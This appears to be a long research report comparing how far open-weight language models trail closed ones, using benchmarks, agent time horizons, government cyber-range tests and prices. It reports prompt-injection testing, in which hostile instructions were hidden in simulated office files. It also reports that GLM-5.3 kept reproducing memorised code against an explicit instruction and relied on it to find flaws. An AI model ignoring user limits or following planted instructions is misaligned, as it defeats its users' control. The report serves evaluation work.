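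In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, chose tests suited to each, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but the latest drop depends on which closed model is taken as the start of the era. The catch-up time fell by nearly half if that model is Claude Opus 4.5, but by less than a third if it is GPT-5.2.

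The most recent series is Raschka's, from December 2026. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out and 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 points and was almost six months behind. Closed models had reached 323 points in June but did not reach 337 until September, so the two open-weight models' lags differed by about three months although their scores differed by 14 points.

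Another analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), applies the Intelligence Index to every open-weight model that set a new record. Its lags range from 2.2 months for V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which was released in December 2024. The higher figure is doubtful because the June 2026 version of the index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, and older models score so low on them that their order is partly noise. On Epoch's scores, V3 was only 3.5 months behind o1-mini when V3 came out.

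| Estimate | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Comparison of open-weight and closed models | About a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023, near-ties count as matches | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Item response theory, 16 benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without near-ties |
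| LessWrong study, 2026 | Time between closed and open-weight models passing the same score, 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, first closed model with an equal or higher score | 2.2 months for V4 Pro, 3.4 for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Item response theory, 15 benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
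| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the closed model that began the agent era | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, first closed model with an equal or higher score | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December. Ergo: 175 and 177 days |

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

DeepSeek itself put V4 Pro roughly three to six months behind the frontier, not two, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper that accompanied the release. It wrote that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at reasoning. In DeepSeek's internal test of agents, V4 Pro approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called the three-to-six-month figure broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

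The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's paper, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek seems to have reported its scores accurately. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests of V4 Pro, and its scores give a lag of 2.2 months. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The choice of tests is therefore a more likely explanation for the low estimate than inaccurate reporting.

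CAISI's nine main benchmarks cover five subjects. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and natural science, and far behind in hacking, abstract puzzles and one of the two software tests. CAISI gives each subject equal weight, however many benchmarks it contains. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks, but if it had used only the main nine, the single hacking test and the single abstract puzzle test would have supplied 40% of V4 Pro's overall result. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with its statistical model.

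The July report shows the effect of this choice, because it leaves ARC-AGI-2 out of its main results and adds a second hacking test. On every non-hacking test that both reports include, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other. Yet V4 Pro was rated level with GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, but some of the apparent progress probably comes from the change of tests.

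CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not have run, say, thirty benchmarks and published only the ten that supported a conclusion. Committing early doesn't guarantee that the suite was well chosen, though. CAISI had evaluated earlier DeepSeek models and could have had some idea of where they were weak.

In a Hacker News thread that enraged_camel started, one commenter soon made a related point, observing that V4 Pro did worst on tests that CAISI had built or kept private. The commenter's charitable explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned the model for public benchmarks. The less charitable one was that the US government had found American models to be best on tests that only it could run. The commenter added that a Chinese evaluator might well reach the opposite conclusion.

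Part of this criticism is wrong. CAISI's July report lists the hacking test as public, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built ARC-AGI-2. Epoch's index is a better answer to the criticism because it does not depend on CAISI's private software test. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on that index, and the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5, with 150.0 in August 2025. That gives a lag of 8.5 months, and CAISI also matched V4 Pro with GPT-5. However, Epoch's index ranks V4 Pro slightly below GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models released earlier in April 2026, while CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

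#### Contamination and held-out tests

Testers keep some benchmarks private because of contamination. If the questions and answers from a public test end up in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can also raise a score without using the questions, by training the model on large numbers of newly created practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. This does improve the model, but the improvement may not extend far beyond the test.

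Two of CAISI's software tests may be an example of this. SWE-Bench Verified is public and consists of real bugs from 12 popular programs. PortBench is private and tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

| CAISI's July results | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
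| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

The open-weight models trail GPT-5.5 by six or seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by at least 34 on PortBench, which is private. Contamination would produce this pattern, but it can't fully explain the difference between open and closed models, because a closed model shows a similar shift. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified and trails it by 17 on PortBench. The two benchmarks may measure different skills, since PortBench involves rewriting an entire program and SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing bugs. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Both results may be correct, because they come from different tests.

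The LessWrong study is broader, covering 17 benchmarks. It divides each one into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model to pass a step and the first open-weight model to do so. About 110 such measurements give a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

The subjects of the tests may explain part of that difference, because all three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private. Some of the private tests are also not fully hidden from closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC tests pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone runs them on a closed model. Both could raise closed models' scores and make the lag look longer. Another problem is that few benchmarks include every important model. Claude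 Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which measurements were reliable enough to keep, and people overruled it only to include more of them.

Even so, private tests are probably the better guide to how long a limit on agents will hold, because working in a company's own files is more like taking an unseen test than a well-known one. One speculation in the study is that the lag is even longer on real work, because large closed developers have more customers and more varied data to learn from.

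Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, partly to appear close behind, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to this alone. He finds that, in use, open-weight models handle long records less well than closed ones and their agents need restarting more often. He says leading American developers pay very large sums for new practice tasks, which followers often buy later at a steep discount. If so, followers will keep up best on work for which such tasks are already on the market. They may take longer to catch up on specialised work in law, accounting or health care.

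High benchmark scores can be misleading for closed models too. Lambert gives the example of Gemini 3, which had excellent results but was used by few people for agents. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own composite score, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

#### Hosting

A tester can run a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners, but has to choose a host for an open-weight model, and that choice can affect the score. A host may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or introduce a bug that makes the answers slightly worse. People who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service, because it might keep their questions, and use another host that promises to store nothing. If that host runs the model badly, the lag on private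 tests will look longer than it is.

CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It ran GLM-5.2 at reduced precision, as Z.ai appears to do for customers, and checked two published scores to make sure this did no serious harm. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai specifying the answer format. Epoch takes the best result from any host, which reduces the risk of penalising a model for bad hosting but does not help if every available result came from a poor host. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis (2026) maintains a separate Endpoint Accuracy Index (an endpoint is the address at which a host serves a model).

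Bad hosting causes measurement error, but it also matters to someone planning to use an open-weight agent, because a customer who rents the model from the same host gets the same degraded answers.

#### Closed models that few people can use

Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index in June 2026 with 60 points, but it was unavailable when Artificial Analysis published that month's results. The best available model, Opus 4.8, had 56. V4 Pro had 44, so it trailed the best closed model by 16 points if Fable 5 is counted and by 12 if it is not. Its lag in months was the same either way, because other closed models had reached 44 points before Fable 5 came out.

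An unreleased model changes the lag only if it reached the open-weight model's score before any public model did. This probably happens often. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. The delay was shorter for Anthropic's Mythos. They count only 114 days until the release of Fable, even if training ended as early as mid-February. Open-weight developers also have a delay before release, but Cloutier and colleagues suggest that Moonshot and Zhipu may spend less time on safety testing. If they do, public dates make the technical lag look shorter than it is. Public dates are still the right ones for customers, who can only use released models.

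### A forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) drew a straight line through the lags on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026. If the lag were zero, a developer's restraint would hold for almost no time beyond the months before its own release.

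Dborin put little faith in the claim in his title. He repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag stayed almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. An index that weights coding heavily would therefore show open-weight models catching up even as they fell further behind on most other measures.

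On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index that Raschka used with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, and its lag was 93 days. Dborin used a different index, so these scores can't show exactly how far off his line was, but an open-weight model at the frontier would very likely have shown up on both. The flat average of nearly five months overstated Kimi's lag and understated Ergo's.

The line is unreliable because it begins near a peak in the lag. On the Intelligence Index, the lag was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out on 26 December 2024. Twenty-five days later, DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts only 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind. Such a line would slope downwards even if little had changed since. The Mozilla growth rates that imply the lag would end in the summer of 2027 warrant the same caution.

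A downward trend in the lag also becomes harder to extend as the lag nears zero. A developer can shorten its lag from ten months to three by learning faster from what others have already done, but to reach zero it has to build a model as good as any on the market and release the weights. By Epoch's measure, Meta did this in July 2024, and closed models were ahead again by mid-September.

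## Controlled tests of open-weight models as agents

An open-weight model that matches a closed one on general benchmarks may still be a poor replacement for it in an agent. Many benchmarks test one answer at a time, while an agent takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Researchers therefore also run models in a scaffold on tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from a minute to several working days, and record how far the models get.

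### Time horizons

METR's time horizons put all agents on a single scale of human working time. To build the scale, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and β describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as CAISI's item response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

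A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so even if a developer stops every agent after an hour, an agent can still do work that would take a person much longer. The people METR pays also start each task without prior context. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

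In June 2025 METR published time horizons for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, after running each model eight times on 131 tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 | 3.9 |
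| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 5 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview (closed) | September 2024 | 22 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (closed) | October 2024 | 29 | 4.6 |
| o1 (closed) | December 2024 | 39 | 6.0 |
| o3 (closed) | April 2025 | 92 | 20 |

The first closed model with a longer 50% horizon than R1-0528 was o1, which is nearly six months older. The original R1 was only three months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Qwen2.5-72B fell slightly short of the first GPT-4, released 18 months before it. All of these lags are rough because METR's intervals are wide, running from 13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528 and from 18 to 82 minutes for o1.

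R1-0528 fell further behind closed models when the required success rate was higher. Its 50% horizon was a third of o3's, but its 80% horizon was less than a fifth. The earliest closed model to beat it at 80% was o1-preview, which makes the lag eight and a half months instead of six. The 80% figures are even noisier than the 50% figures, but they matter more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised overnight.

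Users can compensate for a model's unreliability by running it more than once. In a short LessWrong post, louismegatron argues that Chinese open-weight models can match the best Western ones on METR's tasks if the user runs them twice. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a model that succeeds half the time would have a 75% chance of at least one success in two attempts.

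Attempts at the same task are far from independent, though. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate only from 50% to 58%. The user also has to tell which attempt worked, which is harder for a research memo than for a program that either runs or crashes.

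Later in 2025, METR added only two more open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to louismegatron, the data for the new set include no Chinese model. METR's best test of long tasks therefore leaves out the models most likely to replace a restricted agent, and the 4.4-month lag that Mozilla fitted to METR's data can't be based on METR measurements of any open-weight model released in 2026.

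### Training models to act

METR's log includes no Llama models. Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's general index before the first reasoning models came out and before developers competed to keep agents working longest. It is unknown whether it would also have matched Sonnet as an agent. Qwen2.5-72B, a smaller model released two months later, gives some reason for doubt, since its horizon was less than a third of Sonnet's.

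DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer example of a model that could answer questions much better than it could act as an agent. CAISI included R1 for comparison in its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, while the other three tests require the model to use tools to fix software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) or complete hacking exercises (CVE-Bench and Cybench).

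| CAISI's scores (%) | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

R1 was two points behind GPT-5 on the exam and 38 points behind on software. By November, ten months after R1's release, Kimi K2 Thinking had cut the software gap to seven points, while exam scores, which had little room to rise, had hardly changed. Hacking scores improved less, and K2 Thinking still scored below Claude Opus 4, a closed model five and a half months older, on all three tests that involve tools.

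Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on practice tasks. The model works on a task with real tools, a program checks the result, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. Artificial Analysis (2025) saw K2 Thinking as part of a trend in which this stage of training drives the gains on long tasks with many tool calls. Moonshot says it built the model as an agent that reasons between tool calls and keeps working stably through 200 to 300 of them in a row (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). This is the company's own figure, and it describes stable tool use rather than completed tasks.

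The other Chinese developers were moving in the same direction. Alibaba designed Qwen3-Coder to program unattended for long stretches. Zhipu built GLM-5 for agents that plan, write, debug and revise software on their own, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. GLM-5.2 then brought a context window of a million tokens, the pieces into which a model cuts text. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to hold an agent's whole record. *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) describes a design change called IndexShare, meant to keep the computing manageable at that length.

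This kind of training does not carry over to every task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looked at WeirdML, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, new models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had all reached roughly the same level as each other, but none had caught up with the o1 models.

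### Software projects and office work

PortBench is one of the few independent tests of open-weight agents on a whole software project. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on it than on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI runs hidden test cases on the agent's rewritten program and records the highest share that any version passed, so an agent gets credit for a partly working program.

CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold, with a budget of one million weighted tokens per task, twice what it allowed for SWE-Bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts as 1. Each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token sent to it, including repeats, adds another 0.02. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and receives 20 million in total has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens.

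GLM-5.2 fell further behind GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on PortBench, the bigger task, than on SWE-Bench Verified, but no further behind Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's odds of passing a test case were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and five times as high on PortBench. The ratio rose from 2.8 to 5.6 for Mythos Preview and was 2.2 on both benchmarks for Opus 4.8. If large projects were simply harder for open-weight models than for closed ones, GLM-5.2 should have lost ground to Opus 4.8 too. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may instead be unusually good at something PortBench tests.

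On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The lag on this test was therefore longer than four months, but the result doesn't show by how much.

For newer models, many available figures come from their makers. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts eight of these as coding tests and 12 as agent tests. By Moonshot's figures, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 considers two of the coding tests, ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, informative because they are broad and long, but points out that the list has no tests of cybersecurity or very long inputs.

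Outside testers have confirmed some of this. K3 came first on WebDev Arena, which compares web pages built by models, and matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, where models write fast code for AI chips. scaling01 accepts that K3 is comparable to current American models at coding, but still puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on general ability. Zhipu's own results for GLM-5.3 are mixed. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test built from old software flaws, but did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. The CyberGym win means little because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had described the test two months earlier as essentially saturated, so top scores no longer separate good models.

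Epoch AI's staff also tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and building data tools. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with that work.

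Cloutier and colleagues rate open-weight models more highly. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its money. Their view and Epoch's can both be right, because Anthropic's customers mostly pay for software work that they check and correct as it proceeds, whereas Epoch's agents had to deliver a finished product by themselves. A restraint on autonomy affects unsupervised work most, and open-weight substitutes are weaker at that work.

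CAISI also tested whether agents resist malicious instructions, which it placed in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. None of 31 publicly known methods got GLM-5.2 to follow the instructions. When CAISI used software to search for new methods tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed ones. A company that moves its agents from one of those closed models to GLM-5.2 may therefore lose some security as well as some ability.

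### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI made the most direct comparison of short and long tasks by testing the same open-weight models on a large set of separate exercises and then on a long attack against a simulated network. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

AISI has 96 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. It used 70 of them so that it could compare new models with old ones. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

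On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four difficulty levels, although the hardest level had only eight tasks, so each task was worth 12.5 percentage points. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the long test, AISI used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range has about 20 machines on four connected networks, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps completed.

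On the long task, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and had never been the leading model at hacking. V4 Pro's lag on this task was therefore more than seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

AISI had found lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warned against assuming that this would continue. The closed models GLM-5.2 had matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI also put less trust in the cyber ranges than in the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges, though its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

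### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A few days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test of the model on the same network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Six steps in six weeks is fast progress for open-weight models, but the steps differ in difficulty, and K3 still trailed the top American models by 11.5 steps, more than a third of the path.

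K3 also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 44%. If the rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, which may be enough for a criminal though not for a business. However, nobody defends the simulated network or notices failed attempts, and the designers made sure that a path through it exists. On a real network, the first failure might alert the owner and end the attempt. The two institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once told to and given a way in.

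ExploitBench, the other test in the joint assessment, uses 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser and gives partial credit for 16 milestones on the way to an attack that gives full control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. These averages can hide the ability that matters most, because K3 never achieved full control, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A restraint aimed at that last stage would still have been working in July, even though K3's overall score was more than half of the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview. Within ten weeks, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks of this kind by itself.

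CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting a task. Someone without special access could therefore use K3, which was weaker but would attempt the tasks, or a stronger closed model whose safeguards might block them.

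Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each require many steps that depend on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

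The size of the lag is harder to work out because developers of closed models report a different figure for the same test, the share of all runs that the model completed. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23% of its runs (3 ÷ 13, assuming it never failed in the three scenarios it could solve), which puts it behind Mythos Preview, a restricted model announced four months before GLM-5.3's launch. According to Irregular, GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to achieve results of this kind, eight months before the launch. The lag on this test was therefore probably between four and eight months.

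In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had put into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training, which made the flaw easier to spot. Irregular then told the model not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests. But when someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine, no developer is monitoring it, and its failure to follow a plain instruction suggests that it may also ignore other limits the user sets.

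The broadest estimate comes from Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines about 15 hacking benchmarks in the same way as its general index. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead with 171. Barry concludes from these scores, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that open-weight models are six to seven months behind.

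That lag is measured to October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Measured from GPT-5.5's release to GLM-5.3's, it was just under four months. Timing therefore explains part of the difference between this estimate and the four-month lag on Epoch AI's general index, which is an average over five months. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking (four months) than in general ability (six months). The cyber index includes scores from AISI's and Irregular's tests, so it cannot independently confirm their results. Mantell and Stewart also note that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. None of the tests described here included Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on Raschka's general index.

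### Is the lag longer on long tasks?

Small differences in accuracy per step usually produce larger score gaps on longer tasks. Suppose a closed model gets 99% of steps right, an open-weight model gets 98% right, and one wrong step makes the whole job fail. The closed model would finish 90% of ten-step jobs and the open-weight model 82%. On hundred-step jobs, they would finish 37% and 13%.

This does not by itself make the lag longer. If an open-weight model takes four months to match a closed model's 99% accuracy on single steps, it matches the closed model's old scores on short and long tasks at the same time. The lag is longer on long tasks only if they require an ability that open-weight developers take longer to match than single-step accuracy. That ability could be recovering from mistakes or keeping track of a record that runs to millions of tokens.

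AISI's study is the best evidence that open-weight models trail further on long tasks than on short ones. The lag grew from four months on short tasks to almost seven on the long one for GLM-5.2, and from five to more than seven for V4 Pro. Difficulty alone does not seem to be the cause, as GLM-5.2 kept its four-month lag even on expert-level narrow tasks. But much of this evidence depends on one obstacle in one network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but then it stalled. If it had got past that obstacle, its lag on the long task might also have been four months.

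Other results are less clear. R1's lag of three months on METR's tasks was no longer than its lag on general benchmarks, though its horizon of 27 minutes is short by today's standards. PortBench shows a wider gap with two closed models and the same gap with a third. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, from Lyptus Research, applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, which had a horizon of just over three hours. That lag is between AISI's two figures, as is the length of the tasks.

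So the lag on long tasks was probably two or three months longer in mid-2026, but results from a few more cyber ranges could overturn that. For a developer that limits only long, unattended jobs, seven months is a better estimate than four for how long an open-weight model takes to match a public release. A limit on short jobs would become ineffective sooner.

### Budgets, tuning and stalled runs

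Each of these tests limits how many tokens a model can use, and the limit can greatly affect the results. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex another try at the hacking tasks it had failed, with ten million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, though some of that gain may come from the second try itself. A low limit makes every model look weaker, but it distorts the lag only if open-weight and closed models would gain different amounts from extra tokens. The available checks suggest they mostly would not. AISI repeated its narrow tasks with 50 million tokens each, and both open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. METR expected five of its six DeepSeek and Qwen models to gain little from a larger budget. It could not tell for Qwen2.5-72B, because the service hosting that model was too unreliable for longer runs.

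Lack of tuning is a more serious problem. METR spent about one working day adapting its scaffold to each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A company or criminal group that depends on an open-weight agent can spend weeks on the scaffold and train the model further on the work it needs done. Limits on closed models may therefore stop restricting what such users can do sooner than the tests imply.

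AISI says its data can't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. If it lacked the skill, attackers would have to wait for a better model or train this one further, but if it lost track, a better scaffold or ten minutes of human guidance might be enough. Testers could find out by starting fresh runs from the point where the model got stuck. If GLM-5.2 then made progress, the lag for an attacker willing to supervise it would be closer to four months than to seven.

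## What it costs to run a comparable open-weight agent

Open-weight models usually look cheap per token, but they are less reliably cheap per task, and the strongest ones are expensive to run privately. The cost of a finished task depends on the advertised price per token, how many tokens the agent uses, and how often it fails. An attacker who restarts GLM-5.2 where it stalled pays for every new run, as does a programmer whose agent needs a third attempt at a bug. Someone who wants to use a model without going through a company pays for hardware instead.

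### The price of a token

Providers charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Many charge much less for cached input, which is text the server has processed before. In October 2026 Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens. For the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives September prices of $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million output tokens.

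Such prices can change within months, as DeepSeek's did. In May it made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, which set off a price war. In June it began to retreat by announcing a surcharge for peak hours, as Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. The large increase came in August. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, calculated that peak rates for V4 Pro rose to 12 times the old price for cached input, three times for new input and 4.5 times for output, and that off-peak rates were half the peak rates. The table converts yuan prices to dollars where necessary.

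| DeepSeek V4 Pro, dollars per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
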